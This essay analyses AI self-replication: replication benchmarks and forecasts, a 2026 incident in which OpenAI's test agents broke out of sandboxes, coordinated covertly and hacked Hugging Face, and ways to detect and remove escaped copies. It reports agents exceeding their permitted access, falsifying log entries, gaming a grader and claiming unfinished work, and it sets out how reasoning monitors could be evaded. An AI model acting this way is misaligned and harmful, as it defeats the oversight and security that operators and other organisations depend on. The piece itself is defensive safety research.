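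Anthropic also objects that if one careful developer slowed down to secure its weights and the rest didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that this is why the company now makes some mitigations depend on other developers matching them. The argument has some force, since one secure developer can't stop another's model from escaping. But every developer can make it, and if they all do, none will move first. In response, Anthropic campaigns for rules that would bind them all.

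OpenAI's experience suggests that at least the easier security measures are practical. OpenAI's published figures show that its data center capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Even if monitoring added 20% to all of the company's computing, which it doesn't, growth at that pace would make up the difference in about two months. The two-week pause was an eighth of the roughly four-month lead that the best closed models had over open-weight ones, and it affected only part of OpenAI's research. Neither figure is a good guide to the burden of SL5, though, because isolated networks disrupt researchers' daily work more than monitoring does.

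Waiting for security to get cheaper is risky because engineers can install better monitoring software in weeks, but they can't easily change a building's layout or hardware after construction. A site designed this year without SL5 in mind will probably still be running frontier models, or storing their weights, several years from now.

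## Tests of replication ability and forecasts of its arrival

The time developers have to secure their data centers depends on how soon a model could set up working copies of itself and keep them running without human help, an ability researchers call autonomous replication. In tests in early 2025, the best models failed important parts of this process. By October 2026, several could complete a simplified version of the whole process. No published test has shown that copies can survive when the owners of the machines they run on are trying to remove them, and there are few forecasts of when copies might be able to.

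### What RepliBench measured

The usual baseline is RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AISI published in April 2025. Its designers adapted fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering that starts with a failure and works backwards to everything that has to happen first. AISI's *RepliBench*, the announcement of the results, lists four abilities that a model would need:

- obtaining weights: getting its own weights out of the systems that hold them
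- obtaining resources: acquiring money or computing power for new copies
- replicating onto compute: getting copies to run on new machines
- persistence: keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods

AISI divided these into narrower skills until each was specific enough to test, which gave 20 families of tasks. The announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. The second number is probably right, since *RepliBench*, the paper by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, also gives 86. The paper gives the number of models as five, while the announcement gives seven, perhaps because the announcement's main chart shows only the best five.

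Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. In 15 of the 20 families, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. In their hardest form, this was true of 9 of the 20. Ten tries is a generous allowance, because if tries are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52).

Models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a suitable server from a cloud company. They could get past simple security to copy weights out, but they struggled with more realistic defences and with setting up copies that would keep running. All of them failed a simulated identity check. AISI concluded that the models would have great difficulty using the ordinary financial system without human helpers. It expected later models to do much better on the identity check because image generation had improved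 since the test.

AISI has since tracked progress on 11 of the 20 families. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on average, and two models passed 60% by summer 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models were good at obtaining computing power and money but still had trouble getting copies to run on new machines and keeping access to them. Outside redundancy depends most on those last two abilities. AISI doesn't seem to have published RepliBench results for any model released in 2026.

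### What failing and passing can show

RepliBench tests the parts of replication separately. According to AISI, "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate", but passing every task wouldn't guarantee that they can. A developer could therefore use a model's failure on these tasks as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model would try to replicate.

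A model can do fairly well on each step of replication and still usually fail to complete them all. Suppose replication takes four independent steps. A model with a 50% chance at each step has about a 6% chance of completing all four (0.5^4). At 90% a step, the chance is about 66%. A moderate improvement on the individual steps can therefore make full replication likely.

A model can restart a crashed program any number of times, but a rejected application or a clumsy break-in may alert someone who blocks all further attempts. A score based on ten tries treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmless.

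Failing a task is good evidence of inability only if replication requires that task. AISI limits its claim to "the model we are considering", meaning its own breakdown of the process. It needs this limit because a model that fails an identity check, for example, may still be able to replicate with a person's help or on hardware that nobody rents out. Being unable to keep any copy running would be much stronger evidence, because every route to lasting replication requires that step.

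Models can also score low because they didn't try hard. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they hadn't started, skip steps that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue after noticing that their environment was simulated. The scores therefore partly reflect willingness, and a model that wanted to escape might be more willing than the ones AISI tested.

A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its earlier tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. This is only somewhat reassuring about the RepliBench scores up to 2025. Models can sandbag when researchers tell them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool this kind of monitor, and AISI's detection methods worked less well on a larger model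 with a more complex task.

### What simulated services leave out

AISI ran the tests in a sandbox and, where it could, replaced outside services such as cloud companies and payment processors with simulations. In a real attempt at replication, a cloud company may review an account a week after it is opened, a bank may reverse a payment, or an engineer may wonder what a strange server is doing. Any of these could end the attempt after the point where a test would have recorded a success. Tests also have to stop at some point, but to persist, a copy has to get through months of software updates, hardware faults and bills.

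These omissions make the tests easier than reality, but other omissions make them harder. A test usually gives a model one host. Outside the laboratory there are many hosts, some poorly secured, and a model with several copies running could try many of them at once. A replicating model needs to succeed only often enough to replace the copies it loses.

Making tests more realistic can create new risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute gave AI agents internet access in a hacking test so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people and systems outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

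The evidence on loss of control in general has the same weakness. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on whether they measured what they set out to measure, whether they covered the whole ability, and whether their results would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last criterion. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade, because the two studies they assessed pointed in opposite directions.

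That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. It covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out all the tests from 2026. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to run a highly realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. If they are right, there may be no convincing demonstration of lasting replication before it happens for real.

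### Newer results

The *SOCK* benchmark (September 2025) grades replication and persistence separately. The eight models it tested succeeded on 65% of model-task combinations. The best model's overall score was about seven times the worst's, so claims about what AI can do depend heavily on which model was tested.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported that open-weight models had copied themselves between deliberately vulnerable test machines, and that newer models did so more often than older ones.

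Anthropic's October tests extended to much smaller hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether models could replicate on cheap household devices with an internet connection, such as TV boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Of the models tested, only GLM-5.2 and stronger ones completed the whole simplified process.

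A model with 30 billion parameters is about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3. Getting a small model to run on unfamiliar hardware seems to be the easier part, since a model with 9 billion parameters did it on eight of the nine hardware types that Zhou and Freeman tried. The remaining difficulty is completing all the steps in sequence without a serious mistake. Based on the arithmetic of combined steps, this ability should also improve fastest.

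Concentrated ownership of data center chips would not stop such models or ones that run on gaming cards. But small models on slow household hardware could do much less harm than a frontier model.

Replication tests now carry less weight in developers' own rules than they used to. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger its ASL-3 safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" that didn't require those safeguards by itself, and in 2026 the company removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the abilities that can hold up a release to a category for further research. Both companies may have good reasons, and Anthropic clearly still runs such tests. But a developer that can release a model without a test result has less reason to produce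 one on time, and outsiders have less reason to expect it to publish one.

### Why failures from 2025 are weak evidence now

METR, the organisation that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, measures general progress with a "time horizon". Its tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and the horizon doesn't measure how long the model could operate alone.

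The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, a month before AISI published RepliBench. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because the paper used new, harder tasks, and METR had already warned that its older set was unreliable above 16 hours. Still, it suggests that the horizon has grown about twelvefold since the quarter of AISI's last published RepliBench results.

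If a model with a two-hour horizon can't keep its copies running, that is therefore only weak evidence that a model with a 27-hour horizon would also fail. A pass from 2025 is still much stronger evidence about newer models than a failure from 2025, because newer models can usually do what older ones could. So the inability argument needs new tests for every generation of models, while the evidence against it accumulates.

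Trend estimates also go out of date. In 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, which it called an upper bound on the doubling time. At that pace, starting from GPT-5's time horizon, models would have reached about nine hours by November 2026, a third of what METR found. The two organisations used different tasks, so AISI's estimate wasn't necessarily wrong, but a security plan based on it would now be behind schedule.

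Time horizons are also an imperfect guide to replication ability. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found earlier that models do worse on messier tasks. None of the tasks involves an owner who is trying to get rid of the model. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a 27-hour horizon on software tasks may correspond to a much shorter one on work such as dealing with a suspicious landlord.

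Keeping a copy running might also depend less on completing long tasks than on doing short ones reliably. Much of server maintenance consists of small, separate repairs, and METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Suppose a copy must do one essential chore a day and stops for good if it fails. With 99% reliability, it has a 74% chance of lasting a month but only about a 3% chance of lasting a year. With 99.9% reliability, the chance of lasting a year rises to 69%. METR doesn't publish the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time, because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks. That length might be more informative about persistence than the 27 hours.

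When there are many copies, each can be less reliable than a single copy would need to be, because the population survives unless all of them make fatal mistakes at the same time.

### Published forecasts

Very few people have forecast when AI will replicate autonomously, and fewer have defined replication well enough for their forecasts to be checked. On October 12, 2026, Zhou and Freeman gave the most specific forecast. Hetzscholdt (2026), a commentator, gave a much looser one in September in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a different milestone that could make replication arrive sooner. The table also includes the undated warning from the RepliBench paper.

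| Source and date | What it predicts | Main assumptions | First copy or lasting redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues, April 2025 | Replication ability "could soon emerge" (no date) | Models improve in their weak areas, or people help them | Ability to replicate |
| Hetzscholdt, September 2026 | Shutdown stops being a reliable control everywhere between about 2027 and 2032 | Nobody can recall open weights, and AI can increasingly pay for its own computing | Closest to lasting redundancy |
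| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Small models complete simplified replication by the end of 2026, and real replicators may be possible soon after | Small models keep improving at their past rate | First copies |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI surpasses the best human AI researchers in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Neither |

The first part of Zhou and Freeman's forecast is much better than the second. It extends a measured trend by less than three months to a defined test result, and anyone with the same test can check it in January. The second part, that small replicators "may be possible soon after", is about the world outside the test. It has no date or probability, and whether it comes true depends partly on the security steps that Anthropic left out of its tests. Neither part covers how long copies would last once people started removing them.

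Hetzscholdt's range is the only published one that comes close to addressing lasting redundancy, because shutdown stops being reliable at about the point when no owner or group of owners can remove every copy. It deserves little weight, because the post's summary gives no probability for the range, which is so wide that events in either year would fit it. Its starting point was also soon out of date. In early September, Hetzscholdt wrote that no frontier model could replicate from end to end, and that identity checks and persistence were the main obstacles. Five weeks later, Anthropic reported that several models had done it in simplified form. Persistence against real opposition remains untested, so that part of the argument still stands, and on its own it would favour the later years of the range.

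A threshold in terms of METR's time horizons would give a more precise date. A commenter in an online forum discussion, *algorithmic perfection*, wrote that METR considers a 50% horizon of at least 40 hours necessary for rogue replication, though METR's own explanation of time horizons doesn't mention this threshold. If the commenter is right, and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, models will reach the threshold around late January 2027. They might still be unable to replicate then, because the threshold is a necessary condition and may not be sufficient.

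Lifland and colleagues forecast when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without its AI ones, not when AI could replicate. All of them now expect this in 2027, whereas the most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds largely because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI. An AI that is good at research isn't necessarily good at surviving on other people's computers. But if AI speeds up research this much, forecasts that extend past trends, including Zhou and Freeman's, will tend to give dates that are too late.

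All four sources come from people who study or write about AI risk, and three date from a ten-week period in autumn 2026 when concern about it was unusually high. There seems to be no survey of experts on when models will be able to replicate, and no published probability for any particular year. The date that matters most for how long prevention can last is when copies could last on many independent hosts while their owners, cloud companies and governments try to remove them, and nobody appears to have forecast it.

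### How long a replication event would take

Forecasts cover only when models will become able to replicate, not how fast copies would spread once a model had started replicating. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a small model on household devices would double its number of copies in a matter of days, a rate they consider slow.

Replication that doubles the number of copies every three to seven days is slow compared with ordinary computer worms, but it could still produce redundant outside copies within weeks. Going from one copy to 100 takes between six and seven doublings, or about 20 days if each takes three days and about six and a half weeks if each takes a week. Since most household devices have different owners, 100 devices would mean nearly 100 independent hosts. These times assume that nobody removes any copies, so they are closer to minimums than predictions.

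The doubling time is harder to estimate for a frontier model, and nobody seems to have published a figure. Each copy would need 20 or more data center chips, and their owners might check the model's identity, charge it money or notice it. Copies could start quickly on suitable machines, but finding such machines under independent owners might take much longer than the copying. The doubling time would depend on the number of idle chips, the owners' security and the model's income, none of which is well known.

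A model that is able to replicate itself may not do so. By late 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Developers of closed models can use training and monitoring to keep a capable model from replicating. Once an open-weight model is capable, however, it takes only one person to start a copy and let it spread, and we cannot predict from forecasts of ability when someone will do that.

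## What the incidents of 2026 show about detection

How far a self-exfiltrated model spreads depends on how soon somebody notices and acts. The best evidence on this comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. They had first reached the internet without permission on May 26, 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. There is no sign that they moved any model's weights. But they were working inside one company's research systems, where discovery should be easiest, so the incident is evidence against expecting concentrated hosting to lead to quick discovery.

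### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. Many of the agents worked in sandboxes with no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another, and they got around both limits. In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses. About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research.

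Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Days since May 26 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | 0 | Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team sees signs of it around this time |
| June 27 | 32 | Staff trace a security alert to the agents but let the test continue |
| July 5 | 40 | A second alert leads staff to a serious break-in on an internal software service, which they take offline and rebuild |
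| July 8 | 43 | Agents are back on the internet, a day after OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| July 11 | 46 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 13 | 48 | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| July 16 | 51 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | 54 | A third alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | 55 | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and tells the company |
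| July 29 | 64 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more running version from the same family of models |

People at OpenAI noticed parts of this weeks before July 19. The team that saw the agents online in late May also saw one using the message board. On June 27, on-call staff correctly traced the alert to agents in a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats both as missed warnings, and OpenAI agrees that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

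The information also didn't reach the right people. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 break-in didn't know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. Rebuilding the software service wiped the board as a side effect, but the agents soon set up another. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about without finding out how much the agents had been doing.

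On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible.

The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets (including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool), took full control of one of the machines hosting their sandbox, and created an administrator account that responders deleted early the next morning. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the monitoring credentials, but agents trying to stay hidden would have had an obvious reason to.

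The public found out even later. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21 and credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, which the team did at the third alert. OpenAI did not describe the warnings it had missed in late May and on June 27 until August 26, three months after the first unauthorised access. A government that relied on such disclosures would have learned that a model had escaped long after it happened.

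### Whether any weights left

Starting on May 26, the agents acted on outside systems and gained access to other companies' machines, where programs they had written kept running. News stories often called this an escape, but nobody has reported a copy of the model running on any of these machines. In May, the agents placed small programs on Hugging Face's public hosting service. On July 9, they took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud company Modal, and from July 11 they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's own servers.

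The programs at Hugging Face and Modal carried out instructions and sent back results, while the model directing them stayed on OpenAI's hardware. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, though it suspects that an outside process killed them. The attack had mostly died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. If the model had been running on Hugging Face's servers, it could have carried on.

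The agents had no outside redundancy at any point. OpenAI never lost control in Leike's sense, because it could have stopped every agent by stopping its own tests, but it didn't know that it needed to stop them.

The agents' access outlasted individual runs, however. On July 19, agents using a different internal model came across material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. This did not require a copy of the earlier model to survive. Anyone removing a rogue agent therefore also has to find what it left behind that later agents could use.

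OpenAI doesn't describe any transfer of the weights or any attempt at one. But it also doesn't say that anyone checked, though its technical report is otherwise very detailed about what the agents took. METR and Redwood Research couldn't settle the question because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise and everything after July 13, including July 19, when the agents had administrator access to a research cluster and the most credentials. OpenAI hasn't said whether any of those credentials gave access to stored weights. Afterwards, it moved the research model's saved versions to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys, a sensible precaution whether or not they had been compromised.

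Even so, the agents probably didn't copy any weights out of OpenAI's systems. They were trying to pass a test, and copying themselves elsewhere wouldn't have helped. The weight files would also have been conspicuously large. Agents did bring a 731-megabyte file into OpenAI's systems without anyone stopping them, but the released weights of Kimi K3 are about 2,100 times that size, and those of OpenAI's research model may well be comparable. The argument from size is weaker because OpenAI hasn't said that it was monitoring for large outgoing transfers at the time. It lists such monitoring among the changes it has made since.

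Even a thorough investigation would have struggled with the amount of material. Three people from METR spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught these agents making errors, expects it missed others, and couldn't rule out that the agents had misled it. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) wrote that the limits of the investigation were even more frightening than its findings.

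### Incidents at AISI and Anthropic

The UK's AISI discovered a similar problem within days. Between July 25 and 28, agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm.

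On July 28, AISI's staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving their systems and, as Cyber Daily reported, started an investigation within an hour. They ended the tests and cut off access to the models the same day. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. AISI also hadn't explicitly told the agents what not to do online, which the law firm Pinsent Masons lists among the possible causes.

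In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over transcripts of the company's recent internal tests. In tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tools, the monitors found no breakouts. They did find models exploiting mistakes in how the sandboxes were set up, though none of these cases compromised an outside system. Searching transcripts after a test can reveal activity that nobody noticed at the time, but it happens too late to stop that activity.

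How soon staff notice an agent's activity depends partly on how much data it sends. AISI was monitoring the data that left its network, and the agents sent enough to stand out. A short message typed into a web form would add almost none. Copying a model's weights out should also stand out, since even a compact frontier model takes up more than a terabyte. But a copy already running elsewhere could be as hard to notice as the web form message, because it only has to exchange text and looks like any other AI model at work. A model is therefore probably easier to detect as it leaves than afterwards.

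On July 29, ten days after the alert, OpenAI found a version of the research model running on its own systems. Nobody was hiding it, and staff had been looking for everything related to the model since July 20. They had reported the whole family shut down by July 23, but they had missed this version, which had little traffic.

### How robust a hidden deployment could be

A few months before the Hugging Face incident, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. METR had access to the companies' best internal models and non-public information about how the companies monitored them. The companies could redact that information or drop out silently, and METR admits it sometimes held back unflattering claims, in part to protect its working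 relationships.

METR expected the second half of its conclusion to become outdated quickly and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's three investigators, gives a personal forecast that frontier agents will probably be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

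Cotra's view changed mostly because of how the agents worked together. Cotra had imagined a few agents breaking out separately, but hundreds of them shared discoveries, divided up the work and sometimes gave up on their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Cotra also points out that the agents barely tried to hide their activity from people, and that a later group might try harder.

Greater ambition and teamwork don't necessarily enable agents to survive a determined search. OpenAI's agents didn't face one until July 19, and within a day responders had blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to communicate. Anyone who forecasts lasting deployments has to assume that the next group would do better against that kind of response, and the July incident offers little evidence about whether it would.

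### What this means for concentrated hosting

OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agents were doing, even though it had professional security teams and full control of its machines. It could also read a record of each agent's actions and its written reasoning, which a cloud company can't normally do with a customer's model. The agents were very noisy. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages in under a week, and had earlier caused an outage of an internal service. This weakens one possible argument for the hosting barrier, that a handful of large companies with similar teams and control would soon notice a rogue copy.

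A delay of that length would matter a great deal if the model were replicating. If copies doubled every three to seven days and nobody removed any, one copy would become between about 200 and 260,000 copies in 54 days, compared with at most two in three days. A frontier model would run short of suitable chips before reaching the higher figure, but even 200 copies could be enough for outside redundancy if they had different hosts.

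There are good reasons not to apply the 54 days directly to rogue copies in general, though. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do at their most capable. Its monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. It later found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they had the instructions and software of its public products.

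The test also made the activity harder to recognise. OpenAI hasn't explained why staff let the run continue on June 27, but an alarm about hacking is easy to dismiss when it comes from a hacking test. Part of the agents' motive was specific to the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had already mostly worked out how to produce the answers, and were attacking Hugging Face to learn how to fool an automated grader that they wrongly thought would check their methods.

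Agents that cared only about a grade had little reason to hide from OpenAI's staff, whereas a model that wanted to survive would have reason to. The reduced safeguards make 54 days look too pessimistic as an estimate for a well-monitored system, but the agents' lack of interest in hiding makes it too optimistic. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

The outside companies' experience is a better guide to how well hosts might detect an exfiltrated AI. Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after they first ran commands on its servers, even though its staff didn't know what they were dealing with. That is encouraging, but the agents were stealing data and credentials, which is much more likely to set off alarms than quietly running a model.

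The foothold on Modal lasted about four days and ended after Hugging Face, another victim, warned Modal. OpenAI doesn't mention any earlier alarm at Modal. Modal said that its platform was "not compromised in any way", which is why the intrusion was hard to detect. The agents had broken into a customer's application, so Modal still saw a genuine customer doing its usual work. One case isn't enough to establish how quickly cloud companies find intruders in their customers' accounts.

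Concentration helped OpenAI a great deal once it understood the problem, though it hadn't made the company quick to notice the agents. Because OpenAI owned the machines, it could stop the agents quickly without asking anyone's permission. It blocked the test across its research systems in a day and took the model out of use soon afterwards.

### Thirty minutes to raise the alarm

OpenAI has since aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects the people on duty to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of receiving the alert that it is a false positive. The whole process should therefore take at most an hour, compared with the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stopped runs on July 19.

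OpenAI's one-hour deadline would have been short enough to make a difference at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one server to administrator access across several clusters. It might not be short enough to protect weights. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer files the size of K3's in about 21 minutes. With a tight daily cap on outgoing data, the same transfer would take months, and an hour's delay would hardly matter. So whether the deadline protects the weights depends on how tightly OpenAI limits uploads, and it hasn't published a figure for that.

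The new default is probably more important than the number of minutes. On June 27, staff correctly identified the agents and then let them continue. Under the new rule, confirming that a severe alert is real is a reason to pause, and staff need positive evidence to continue. OpenAI is also working on a system that would automatically end tests if nobody responds.

But the countdown to the deadline starts only when a monitor flags something. On May 26 no monitor did, or at least no flag led to action, so the deadline wouldn't have covered the longest part of the delay. OpenAI says that its monitors now cover far more of its research, and that the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI knew about the incident when it improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour. A test on behaviour that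 nobody had studied beforehand would be more convincing.

Anthropic has built a system that uses a classifier to detect aggressive attempts to probe or leave a test environment. When the classifier detects one, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts someone. Because it doesn't wait for a person, it responds almost immediately to behaviour that the classifier detects, but it doesn't stop behaviour that the classifier misses. It could also end legitimate tasks by mistake, which is easier to accept in a test than in a product that customers rely on.

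All of these monitors depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so the recorded command wasn't the one that had run. The cases it found were small and obvious experiments, though it couldn't exclude subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors read different records from the ones METR received.

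The agents described what they were doing and why in their written reasoning. They don't seem to have tried to disguise it, possibly because they assumed the grader wouldn't look there, though METR isn't sure why they would have assumed this. OpenAI's new monitors rely heavily on written reasoning, so they would be much less useful against a model that had learned to keep its plans out of it.

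## Finding and shutting down copies that have spread

Once a model runs on other people's computers, its developer's security no longer helps, and stopping the spread depends on whether the owners of those computers remove copies faster than new ones start. Nobody has yet had to do this, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, emergency exercises, legal analysis and police operations against networks of hacked computers. It suggests that concentrated chip ownership would speed up removal at the large cloud companies, but that governments have few clear legal powers to order removal anywhere else.

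### The race between removal and spread

Whether a population of copies grows depends on how long an average copy runs before somebody removes it, and how long it takes to start another:

successors per copy = average life ÷ average time to start a new copy.

The population grows only if the result is above one. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. Nobody has measured either quantity for an AI model running outside its developer's control.

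| Illustration | Average life | Time to start a new copy | Successors per copy | 100 copies after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster removal | 20 days | 30 days | 0.67 | About 5 |
| Slower removal | 40 days | 30 days | 1.33 | About 450 |

The last column assumes that a copy's chance of being removed and its chance of starting another each stay constant from day to day. If so, luck matters a great deal when there are few copies. Even in the growing case, a single copy and all its descendants have a 75% chance of dying out (30 ÷ 40), because somebody may remove the first copy before it starts a second. With 10 copies, the chance that they all die out falls to about 6% (0.75^10), and with 20 to about 0.3%.

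Removing a copy in the first days is worth far more than removing one later. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, calls this period the "self-exfiltration window". In this window, the model already operates independently, but it has no redundant copies and still depends on computers that people can identify.

How long a copy survives depends on how long people take to notice it, work out whose hardware it is on, and get the owner to act. If noticing takes weeks, a faster response from the owner makes little difference. If noticing took 54 days, as it did for OpenAI in 2026, a copy that started another every 30 days would have 1.8 successors on average, even if the hardware's owner then removed it instantly.

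Small models on household devices would leave even less time. If their number doubles every three to seven days when nobody removes any, each copy starts another every four to ten days on average. To stop the spread, people would have to remove the typical copy within that time, which few owners of TV boxes would manage. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) accept the same limit in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study of cutting off an AI's electricity. They write that "pulling the plug is unlikely to work" if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere before people detect it and issue an order.

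### What concentration changes

Suppose that copies land on chips in proportion to who owns them, that each copy starts another every 30 days, and that the five hyperscalers, which own 71% of the chips, remove copies after five days on average. The number of copies would then grow only if the other owners took more than about 91 days on average to remove theirs. If all the copies ran on the other owners' chips, that limit would fall to 30 days.

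The second case is probably more realistic. Companies that remove copies quickly are likely to be better at keeping them out too, so the surviving copies would accumulate on chips whose owners are slower to remove them. Fast removal by the hyperscalers would still keep the copies off most of the world's chips, but it couldn't end the outbreak by itself.

Large cloud companies can act fast because they don't need anyone's permission. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, lets the company suspend an account immediately if the customer's use poses a security risk, and Amazon has staff on duty at all hours. A university whose cluster has been broken into can also switch off its own machines without permission, but it may have nobody on duty to do so at night or on weekends.

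Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, from the most precise to the most disruptive.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Voluntary disconnection and cancelling credentials | Developer, cloud company | The AI holds accounts that nobody knows about |
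| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Forced disconnection from networks | Network companies, data center operator | Many companies have to act, under untested legal powers |
| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

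Once copies have spread to other hosts, the operators of those facilities have to find and remove them. Concentration helps most at this stage, since one operator may be able to remove many copies. But Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. They also warn against treating the failures in the ladder as independent, since a capable AI might cause several at once, for instance by sending false monitoring data to the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

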